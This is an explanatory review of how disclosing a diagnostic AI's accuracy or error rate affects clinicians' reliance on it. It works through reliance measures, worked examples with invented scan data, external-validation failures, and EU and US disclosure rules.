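# Effects of disclosing a diagnostic AI's accuracy or error rate on how far clinicians rely on it

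## Stated accuracy, error rates and measures of reliance

Diagnostic AI systems sort medical images, heart traces or patient records into categories such as "suspicious" and "normal". A clinician usually sees the output and makes the final diagnosis. The maker or the hospital often tells the clinician the system's stated accuracy, which is the share of cases it got right in an earlier test. They hope that clinicians will then follow the AI when it is right and resist it when it is wrong.

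Suppose a hospital tells a radiologist that its mammography AI is 90% accurate. She reads a scan and finds nothing, then sees that the AI has marked a region as suspicious. The 90% summarises performance over many cases, so she cannot use it to determine whether the AI is right about this scan. She may decide that 90% is better than her own record and call the patient back. If she reasons this way every time, she will call patients back whether the AI's prompts are right or wrong. A high figure might make her follow the AI more on every scan, and a low figure less. To protect patients from wrong advice in particular, disclosure has to help her distinguish the AI's wrong prompts from its correct ones.

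A clinician also forms her own view of the system as she works with it. The AI's observed accuracy is the share of cases she sees it get right, and this may differ from its stated accuracy.

### What wrong advice does to clinicians

The worry about wrong advice is based on experiments with practising clinicians. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. The journal *Radiology* published the study on 14 July 2026, according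 to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

The harmful advice in these cases was the absence of a prompt. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixated on these scans slightly less often than before, 0.44 times per second against 0.47. On the false alarms, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, so they evidently did not copy whatever the AI displayed. Part of both changes could come from readers calling back fewer women in the second round, since everyone did the unaided round first. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists further limits that the researchers acknowledged, including a single vendor's software and readers with little experience of using AI. Because the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 scans, the 32-point drop measures how much a miss by the AI can hurt when it happens,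 but not how often misses happen in routine screening.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. About 28% of the radiologists, and 42% of the physicians from internal and emergency medicine, got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI. Whether the advice was labelled as AI or human made no difference to diagnostic accuracy. The physicians saw the advice together with the X-ray, so their unaided answers are unknown.

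### Accuracy and its relatives

"90% accurate" can describe quite different systems. Suppose that 1,000 patients pass through a clinic, that 200 of them have the disease, and that the AI sorts them like this:

| | AI positive | AI negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Healthy | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Six measures come out of these four cells.

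| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all patients whom the AI classifies correctly | (160 + 740) / 1,000 | 90% |
| Sensitivity | share of diseased patients whom the AI classifies correctly | 160 / 200 | 80% |
| Specificity | share of healthy patients whom the AI classifies correctly | 740 / 800 | 92.5% |
| Prevalence | share of patients in this setting who have the disease | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
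| False discovery rate (FDR) | share of the AI's positive results that are wrong | 60 / 220 | 27.3% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | share of the AI's negative results that are wrong | 40 / 780 | 5.1% |

Accuracy counts 40 missed cases and 60 false alarms alike as errors, although they have very different consequences for the patient. Sensitivity and specificity separate the two, but they depend on the patient's true condition, which the radiologist does not know. The false discovery rate (FDR) and false omission rate (FOR) are calculated from the AI's output, which she can see. In this "90% accurate" system, 27% of positive results and 5% of negative results are wrong, though both rates would change in a clinic with a different prevalence. Many publications instead give the positive predictive value, which is 100% minus the FDR, and the negative predictive value, which is 100% minus the FOR.

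All of these numbers except prevalence also depend on the cut-off for a positive result. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported that an AI for screening mammography had a sensitivity of 74.4% when only its "elevated risk" category counted as positive. Counting intermediate-risk scans as well raised sensitivity to 94.0% and the share of examinations with a positive result from 14.0% to 41.8%.

Some systems also give each output a confidence score, the AI's estimate of the probability that the output is correct. These scores are useful to the extent that they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches how often outputs with that score are correct.

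### Answer, advice, answer

To measure how advice changes a decision, researchers usually have participants answer, see the AI's answer, and answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this sequence from older research on human advisers and argued that without the first answer, nobody can trace how the person would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found some version of the sequence in 20. The participants were lay people rather than domain experts in 20 of the 22.

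An invented data set shows what can be computed from such an experiment. Two radiologists, A and B, each read the same 100 scans and say whether cancer is present. The AI is right on 90 of them. For simplicity, A and B give the same first answers, which are right on 78 scans, and neither changes an answer that the AI confirms.

| First answer | AI's answer | Scans | A's final answer matches the AI's | B's final answer matches the AI's |
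|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 100 | 94 | 94 |

Two common measures come from *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's, here 94% for both radiologists. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the AI's answer. Radiologists A and B each initially disagreed with the AI on 20 scans and switched on 14, so both have a switch fraction of 70%.

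On these two measures A and B are the same reader, yet A ends with 88 correct diagnoses and B with 84. What separates them is when they switched. Schemmer and colleagues capture this with two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the user adopts the AI's correct advice, among those where the user was first wrong and the AI right. A scores 12/16, or 75%, and B 10/16, or 62.5%.
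- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the user keeps a correct answer, among those where the user was first right and the AI wrong. A scores 2/4, or 50%. B scores 0/4.

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance (rejecting correct AI advice), and a low RSR indicates over-reliance (following incorrect AI advice). Schemmer and colleagues exclude the 80 scans on which the reader and the AI agreed from the start, because reliance can't be observed when all three answers are the same. Other researchers count the six scans in the bottom row as over-reliance because the final answer matches a wrong output, but this makes mistakes the reader had already made look like effects of the AI's advice.

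Neither ratio means much without the other. Suppose the hospital now warns A that the AI makes mistakes, and A responds by switching half as often on every kind of disagreement. A follows wrong advice once instead of twice, so RSR rises from 50% to 75%, and the warning looks successful by that measure alone. But A also accepts only 6 useful corrections instead of 12, so RAIR drops to 37.5% and correct diagnoses fall from 88 to 83. The warning has reduced A's reliance on both right and wrong advice without making A better at spotting a bad suggestion.

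Adding RAIR and RSR gives a quick check on whether a reader switches more readily when the AI is right than when it is wrong. If she switches at the same rate in both cases, her RAIR equals that rate and her RSR equals 100% minus it, so the two add up to 100%. A's original scores add up to 125% and B's to 62.5%, which means that B yielded more readily to wrong advice than to right. A sum above 100% does not prove that the reader recognises the AI's errors, because she may feel less sure of her first answer on the scans she got wrong and change it more easily there.

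### The measures applied to physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the ratios with an experiment on dermatology questions. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw a language model's answer with the source texts it cited, and then kept or revised their own answers. Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

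In 171 decisions, the physicians were initially wrong and the model was right. They adopted its answer in 110 of these, a RAIR of 64.3%. In 48 decisions, they were initially right and the model was wrong. They kept their answer in 31 of these, an RSR of 64.6%. The two rates add up to about 129%, which means the physicians followed correct advice considerably more often than incorrect advice, but they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the model wrongly contradicted them. The RSR is imprecise because it is based on only 48 decisions (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). Every physician also answered twice, so some revisions may reflect a second look at the question rather than the model's advice.

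Chanda and colleagues then split the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one cited source supported the model's answer. When physicians saw support, RAIR was 76.9% and RSR was 34.8%. When they did not, RAIR was 34.0% and RSR was 92.0%. Physicians seem to have taken the citations as a reason to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, although their own ratings of the sources do not show that the citations caused the difference.

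By contrast, dermatologists in an earlier German experiment rarely changed their minds after receiving AI advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured an RSR of 85.6% and a RAIR of 10.0% among 223 dermatologists classifying skin lesions. The high RSR is therefore weak evidence that they could recognize wrong advice. AI support raised their accuracy by an average of one percentage point.

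### Why trust ratings and agreement fall short

Many studies do not report these ratios, and instead ask participants how much they trust the AI or count how often their final answers match the AI's. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians and found that trust was the most commonly measured attitude and agreement the most commonly measured behaviour. Only 13 of the studies analysed correct and incorrect advice separately.

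Clinicians' trust in an AI, which is an attitude, can differ from their reliance on it, which is a behaviour. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice as worse when they believed it came from an AI, but the AI label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found lower average trust in incorrect recommendations, yet the participants accepted half of them. If clinicians report more trust after learning that a system is 95% accurate, the disclosure has evidently affected their attitude, but it is still unknown whether they catch more of the system's mistakes.

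The agreement fraction measures behaviour, but it also counts cases where the advice changed nothing. A reader in the invented example who ignored the AI would still agree with it 80% of the time. The switch fraction removes those cases, which is why *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats it as the stricter measure. However, it still counts good and bad switches together. If disclosure raises either fraction, readers may be accepting more useful corrections, more errors, or both.

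A convincing test of disclosure would compare RAIR and RSR between readers who saw the accuracy figure and readers who did not, on the same cases. But when the AI and the readers are both accurate, few cases determine RSR (4 scans in 100 in the invented example, and 48 of 736 decisions in the dermatology study). Researchers can add more AI errors to the test set, as Taib and colleagues did with their mammograms. However, an AI that is wrong on nearly half the cases no longer performs like one that is 90% accurate, and readers who learn which answers were right may notice.

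## Why one accuracy figure cannot identify the wrong case

An accuracy of 90% is an average over all the cases tested. If the AI does as well in the clinic as it did in the test, a radiologist who knows the figure can expect about 100 errors in her next 1,000 scans. But as Rechkemmer and Yin note in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), accuracy offers little insight into how likely any individual prediction is to be correct, so she cannot use it to rank the scans by their risk of error.

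*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) uses a measure of how well an AI's confidence scores separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. The measure compares the scores of one correct and one incorrect output, each chosen at random. If the correct output always has the higher score, the scores separate the two groups perfectly. If it does so only half the time, the scores are useless for telling them apart. An AI that gives every output a confidence score of 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but every comparison is a tie, so its scores can't show which outputs are more likely to be wrong. A radiologist who has only the AI's stated accuracy can't learn this from that figure either.

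### What random overrides cost

Since the AI is wrong on one scan in ten, the radiologist might decide to overrule it on one scan in ten. Suppose that each scan has two possible answers, so that overruling a wrong output always produces the right one, and that she picks a share *r* of the scans at random. The AI is right on 90% of the scans she leaves alone, and she is right on 10% of those she overrules:

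accuracy = 0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.1*r* = 0.9 − 0.8*r*

When *r* is 10%, accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. Out of 1,000 scans she overrules 100, which fixes about 10 errors and creates about 90. If a missed cancer and a false alarm count as equally bad, overruling helps only on a group of scans where the AI is wrong more than half the time, which is more than five times its usual error rate of 10%.

People sometimes override an automated aid about as often as it errs, a habit psychologists call probability matching. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, cite earlier experiments in which people who could not check an aid's judgment deferred to it about as often as it was right.

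### What a reader can do with the figure

The radiologist does not have to choose at random, since she has read the scan herself. Suppose she is right on 80% of scans and the AI on 90%, and that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI errs no more often on the scans she gets wrong than on the others. They can disagree in two ways:

- The AI is right and she is wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of all scans.
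- She is right and the AI is wrong on 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of all scans.

So they disagree on 26% of scans, and the AI is right on 0.18/0.26 of those, or about 69%. With *a* for the AI's accuracy and *h* for hers, the general formula is

P(AI right | disagreement) = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

When the clinician and the AI agree, the AI is right about 97% of the time (0.72/0.74). The 90% figure is an average over cases where they agree and cases where they disagree, and she can see which kind of case she has.

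If she knows nothing more, she should accept the AI's answer whenever they disagree, because the AI is right in 69% of those cases and she is right in 31%. Her accuracy then rises from 80% to 90%. She accepts every useful correction, so her RAIR is 100%, but she also abandons every right answer that the AI contradicts, so her RSR is 0%. A reader who uses the stated accuracy sensibly and has no other information therefore over-relies as much as possible.

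To do better, she needs to know something about the scan in front of her. One thing she may know is how sure she is. Suppose that her 80% is made up of two equal halves, one of clear scans on which she is right 95% of the time and one of murky scans on which she is right 65% of the time, and that the AI is right on 90% of both. Putting 0.95 and 0.65 into the formula in place of *h* gives:

| | Clear scans | Murky scans | All scans |
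|---|---|---|---|
| Her accuracy alone | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Share of scans on which they disagree | 14% | 38% | 26% |
| AI right when they disagree | 32% | 83% | 69% |

The clinician should keep her own answer on the clear scans and defer to the AI on the unclear ones. She would then be right on 95% of the clear half and 90% of the unclear half, or 92.5% overall, which is better than either she or the AI does alone.

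The formula gives exactly 50% when *h* equals *a*, so with a 90% accurate AI, she should overrule it only when she is more than 90% sure of her own answer. The stated accuracy is useful for setting this threshold. If the AI were 97% accurate, she would not be sure enough even on the clear scans and should always defer to it. If it were 60% accurate, she should never defer to it. Li and Steyvers derive the same threshold for the reverse case, where the reader's certainty is constant and the AI's confidence score varies from case to case.

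The radiologist can therefore use the accuracy figure to decide how sure she must be before overruling the AI, but she has to judge from the scan whether she is that sure. This also assumes that she judges her own certainty well. A radiologist who feels 95% sure on scans where she is right 70% of the time will overrule the AI too often, even if she knows its accuracy exactly.

### Threshold and discrimination

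Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, has separate measures for these two things. Discrimination is how well someone tells signal from noise, and the threshold (or criterion) is how much evidence they require before they say "signal". Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this to people who receive AI advice. Correct advice is the signal and incorrect advice the noise, and following the advice counts as saying "signal". In terms of the two reliance ratios, with two possible answers per case:

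- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(RAIR) − *z*(1 − RSR)
- threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(RAIR) + *z*(1 − RSR)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means someone follows right and wrong advice equally often. *c* is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it.

Berger and colleagues analysed ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions, including two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Those averages give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, meaning that people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and strongly reluctant to switch.

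The next table shows what happens if *d′* stays at 0.43 and only the threshold moves. It uses 100 cases with 34 disagreements, and the AI is right in 21 of those and wrong in 13, as in the pooled data.

| Threshold | *c* | RAIR | RSR | Correct decisions in the 34 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reluctant than observed | 1.0 | 22% | 89% | 16.1 |
| As observed | 0.63 | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
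| Neutral | 0 | 59% | 59% | 19.9 |
| Close to the best possible | −1.1 | 91% | 19% | 21.5 |

Suppose a high accuracy figure moves people from the second row to the last. They make four more correct decisions per 100 cases, but they also follow 81% of the wrong advice that contradicts a right answer, up from 20%. A warning that moves them from the second row to the first lowers RAIR and raises RSR. Changing the threshold cannot raise both ratios together, because that requires a higher *d′*. With discrimination this weak, even the best threshold gives only half a correct decision more than the 21 from following the AI every time.

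How much people gain from changing their threshold depends on whether they or the AI are better at the task. In one data set, lay people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, against 87% for the AI. They would have gained a lot just by following the AI more often, and an accuracy figure is a reasonable way to persuade them to do so. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative and were right 88% of the time, against 84% for the AI. Their threshold was already close to neutral. Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure in which a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. On the book reviews, advice could have matched that procedure only if people had become much better at telling right advice from wrong.

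In an early test of disclosure, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) simulated a rifle-mounted device that helps soldiers identify a target by querying a transponder on the target's helmet. If the device gets no reply, it reports "unknown", which can mean an enemy or a friend without a working transponder. The researchers varied the device's reliability, told half of the participants how reliable it was, and measured reliance by how far participants shifted their threshold for shooting. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their threshold to it more appropriately than those who did not. Disclosure helps because a soldier who knows how often "unknown" means an enemy can decide how much more evidence to demand before shooting. But the reliability figure is the same for every "unknown", so the soldier still has to look at each target to tell whether it is a friend.

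Bartlett and McCarley list this study among several in which people moved their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. They found the same in three experiments of their own, in which 113 adults decided whether images of coloured dots contained more blue or more orange. Participants were told that an automated aid was correct 93% of the time and incorrect 7% of the time. They were right on roughly 85% of images alone and 90% with the aid, but could have reached 93% by always copying it. They moved their threshold towards the aid's answer about half as far as they should have. Because everyone knew the accuracy figure, the experiments cannot isolate its effect, but they show that people who know it can still do worse than if they had simply copied the aid.

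The researchers also tried to work out how participants decided when to overrule the aid. In one model, participants overruled it when the image looked clear enough to them, like the radiologist with her clear scans. In another, each participant deferred to the aid at random, at a personal rate unrelated to the image. The two models fitted the data equally well, but Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first, mainly because the second requires that people have no common tendency at all in how often they defer.

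### The same 90% in different clinics and on different scans

So far the AI's chance of being right has been 90% whatever its output, but the FDR and FOR usually differ, and both change with prevalence even when accuracy does not. An AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is 90% accurate at any prevalence, because it classifies nine in ten patients correctly in both the diseased and the healthy group. The table follows 1,000 patients through a screening programme and 1,000 through a specialist clinic:

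| | Screening, 1% prevalence | Specialist clinic, 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, AI positive | 9 | 270 |
| Diseased, AI negative | 1 | 30 |
| Healthy, AI positive | 99 | 70 |
| Healthy, AI negative | 891 | 630 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| FDR | 99/108 = 91.7% | 70/340 = 20.6% |
| FOR | 1/892 = 0.1% | 30/660 = 4.5% |

In the screening programme, a positive result has about an 8% chance of being right, so a radiologist who takes 90% to be that chance greatly overestimates it. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the AI is useful there, because someone who declared every patient healthy would be 99% accurate but find no disease.

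An FDR of 92% is not by itself a reason to dismiss the positives. A positive result raises a patient's risk from 1% to about 8%, and since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look, an 8% risk may justify another test. The 50% break-even point for overruling the AI holds only when both kinds of error do equal harm.

The FDR and FOR, which some experiments have given to readers, divide the scans into two groups with different risks of error. Within each group, though, the old problem returns, because all 108 positives in the screening programme carry the same FDR and nothing in it distinguishes the 9 patients with the disease from the 99 without. (Prevalence is also only one of the reasons why a figure may not hold at a new hospital.)

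The cases covered by a single accuracy figure can vary just as much in difficulty. Suppose that 80% of scans are easy and the AI is right on 98% of them, while 20% are hard and it is right on 58%. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. In 1,000 scans, it makes 16 errors on the 800 easy ones and 84 on the 200 hard ones.

A radiologist who follows the AI whenever she is less than 90% sure of her own answer will sometimes make the wrong choice on both easy and hard scans. On an easy scan, she will keep an answer she is 94% sure of, although the AI is right on 98% of these scans. On a hard scan, she will give up an answer she is 75% sure of for the AI's, which is right only slightly more than half the time. If she could recognise the hard scans and was right on 70% of them herself, she could follow the AI on the easy scans and rely on her own reading on the hard ones, for an overall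 accuracy of 92.4%.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. They used a game to test whether people can learn one. An AI judged whether each object on an assembly line was defective, and players, who could not judge the objects themselves, decided whether to accept its verdict. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and could press a button to get the correct answer for no reward. If the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who knows only its accuracy should accept every verdict and will earn an average of 2 cents per object. Someone who knows the error boundary will earn an average of 3.6 cents, because they can press the button whenever the AI is wrong.

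The players learned from feedback after each object and came closer to perfect play over the rounds. One of them first suspected that the AI failed only on small red circles, then worked out that it failed on small circles of any colour. Scores were higher when one combination of features marked the errors than when two did, and people learned better when the AI always failed on the marked objects than when it failed on only some of them. This kind of learning is harder with scans, because the features that make an AI fail are seldom as visible as size and shape, and a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a patient had cancer.

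### When the reader and the AI miss the same cases

The 69% in the disagreement formula depends on the AI's and the radiologist's errors being independent, but scans that are hard for the AI are often hard for the radiologist too. Suppose she is right on 87.5% of the easy scans and 50% of the hard ones, which is still 80% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 44 scans in 1,000 (2 easy and 42 hard), compared with 20 if their errors were independent across all scans. The table compares these two situations with an extreme one, in which the AI is wrong only on scans that she also gets wrong.

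| Per 1,000 scans | Independent errors | Shared hard scans | AI errs only where she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 744 | 800 |
| Only the radiologist wrong | 180 | 156 | 100 |
| Only the AI wrong | 80 | 56 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 44 | 100 |
| AI right when they disagree | 69% | 74% | 100% |
| Both wrong when they agree | 2.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy if she always picked the right side | 98% | 95.6% | 90% |

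The AI is 90% accurate and the radiologist 80% accurate in all three columns. As their errors overlap more, she has fewer chances to improve on the AI by overruling it, and in the last column she has none. Their agreement also becomes less reassuring. When both make the same error, nothing prompts her to look again, so she won't catch it by using a better threshold or by getting better at spotting bad advice when they disagree.

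In clinical data, AI errors overlap with human errors. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the language model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician's first answer was also wrong in 44 of those. If the errors were independent, the expected number would be about 27. The tie-breaking procedure of Berger and colleagues gives further evidence, because the second person never saw the AI's answer. That person sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. If AI and human errors were unrelated, the second person should have been right about equally often in both situations.

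Recent studies outside medicine have also found that people and AI models tend to make errors on the same questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between their errors on questions about AI safety, where 0 would mean independence. Two AI models had a correlation of 0.60 with each other, so a human reader still added more than a second model would. Someone who always chose correctly between a human panel's answer and a model's would have been right on 78% to 79% of the questions, compared with about 87% if the errors had been independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found positively correlated errors in forecasting and, more modestly, in predicting the results of social science studies. Instructing the language model to argue against the human view or to correct for human mistakes did not reliably remove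 the correlation.

How much overlap in errors is too much depends on how the two judgments are combined. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) considers the rule of following whichever side is more confident, using the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, the rule probably cannot make them more accurate together than either one is alone, but at a correlation of 0.40 it can. The cut-off between these correlations is exact only under narrow conditions, so the numbers are best read as an illustration.

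A clinician can also go wrong by overlooking the overlap between her own evidence and the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who knows how good each source is but wrongly treats the two as independent. She gains less from the AI than she expects because she already has part of its information, and she counts that part twice. A radiologist may be doing this if she suspects cancer because of a bright spot and feels confirmed when the AI marks the same spot. With the shared hard scans in the table, she would estimate a 2.7% risk that she and the AI are both wrong when they agree, but the true risk is about twice that.

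## Where the disclosed figure comes from and whether it holds locally

A radiologist who uses the stated accuracy to decide when to overrule the AI needs that figure to hold for her own patients. The developer measured it on other patients, by running the AI on a set of cases and counting how many outputs matched the correct diagnosis. The result depends on which cases were used, who decided the correct diagnoses, and where the developer set the cut-off for a positive result, so two developers could honestly report different figures for the same AI.

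### How a test set produces a number

Suppose an AI catches 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. A developer who tests it on a set where 80% of the tumours are large will report a sensitivity of 88%. In a screening programme where only 40% are large, the same AI will catch 74%. Sensitivity varies with the kind of disease patients have, even though it does not depend directly on how many patients have the disease.

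Developers also decide which cases to leave out. If an AI cannot process 50 of 1,000 scans because the image quality is too poor, and it is right on 900 of the other 950, its accuracy is 94.7% when the unreadable scans are excluded. Counting them as failures lowers the figure to 90%, which is the share of all scans for which the hospital gets a correct output.

Because cancer is rare in screening, developers often add cancer cases to the test set. At 1% prevalence, a test set with 200 cancers would otherwise need about 20,000 scans, each with a confirmed diagnosis. This enrichment makes the false discovery rate (FDR) look far lower than it will be in practice, since the FDR depends on prevalence. It can also change the accuracy. When half of the patients have cancer, an AI with 80% sensitivity and 92.5% specificity has an accuracy of 86% and an FDR of 9%. At the 1% prevalence seen in screening,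 the same AI has an accuracy of 92% and an FDR of 90%.

To count errors, the developer needs a reference standard, the source of the diagnosis that counts as correct. Suppose biopsies and two years of follow-up reveal 100 cancers in a test set, but a panel of radiologists who see only the scans recognises 80 of them. The AI marks 72 of those 80 and 3 of the other 20. Its sensitivity is 90% (72/80) if the panel is the standard, but 75% (75/100) if biopsy and follow-up are. Using the panel leaves out the 17 cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and counts the three that only the AI found as false alarms.

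Sensitivity also depends on the cut-off, which is why the screening AI mentioned earlier had two valid sensitivities, 74.4% and 94.0%. Some developers avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the AI gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC measures how well the AI ranks patients, but a clinician can't use it to work out how many alerts will be wrong at her hospital's cut-off.

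### What happens at another hospital

External validation means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where its developer built it. The best-known failure involved a model that scored inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American maker of electronic health record software, supplied the model to hospitals and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63.

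At the cut-off examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays. It caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. A clinician could not have predicted the 33% or the 88% from the developer's AUC alone.

Part of the gap came from what the researchers counted as one prediction. The AUC of 0.63 comes from evaluating the model once per hospital stay. When Wong and colleagues evaluated whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76, and the top of that range just reaches the bottom of Epic's. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures do not describe its current product.

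Performance at a new site can also be better than expected. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection* (Campanella and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that predicts from a microscope slide whether a lung tumour carries an EGFR gene mutation. Its AUC was 0.847 on slides from the developers' own centre and 0.870 on slides from elsewhere. In a silent trial, where the AI ran on new patients without influencing their care, its AUC was 0.890. The developers did this testing themselves, whereas the Michigan researchers were checking another organisation's product.

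By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices, of which fewer than 2% had support from randomised trials, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Developers can measure accuracy without a randomised trial, but a trial can show whether clinicians make better decisions when they receive the AI's advice, which an accuracy figure cannot.

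### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of high-risk AI to give accuracy information to "deployers", the organisations or professionals who use a system, such as hospitals. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for use must include:

- the level of accuracy that the developer tested and that users can expect, and the metrics behind it;
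- any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level;
- when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the training, validation and test data.

The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises Article 15 as a duty to design systems that are accurate, robust and protected from cyber threats. The article also requires developers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, but it sets no minimum percentage and lets developers choose the metric. A developer could therefore comply by declaring a figure from an enriched test set, provided that the instructions also explain what might make the AI perform differently in use.

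None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I. Most high-risk diagnostic AI falls under the medical device laws in Annex I, so the 2028 date applies to it.

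A hospital that receives these instructions might not show them to radiologists at their workstations. Article 13 requires information that deployers can understand and use, but it does not require an accuracy figure beside each output.

### The American rule and its repeal

The United States came closer to showing clinicians the figure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, an ONC rule known as HTI-1 required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes the format as plain language that users could see directly, open from a menu or reach by a link.

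The attributes covered much of what a reader needs to interpret an accuracy figure, including validity in test data and in external data, where available. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) also lists the setting of the external validation, who carried it out and how well the patients represented different demographic groups. If those fields were complete, a clinician could see whether anyone other than the developer had checked the figure, and on which patients.

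On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes the requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will no longer have to display source attributes or meet the certification programme's risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirement still applies until then.

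ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the repeal, accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside. But it reports that most public comments on the issue opposed removal, and that some commenters named hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams as the real readers. Those teams could use a card to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to check its performance against the vendor's promises. After the repeal, they will have to ask for the same information in their contracts. FDA review will not always replace the cards either, because it does not cover many decision-support tools inside health records.

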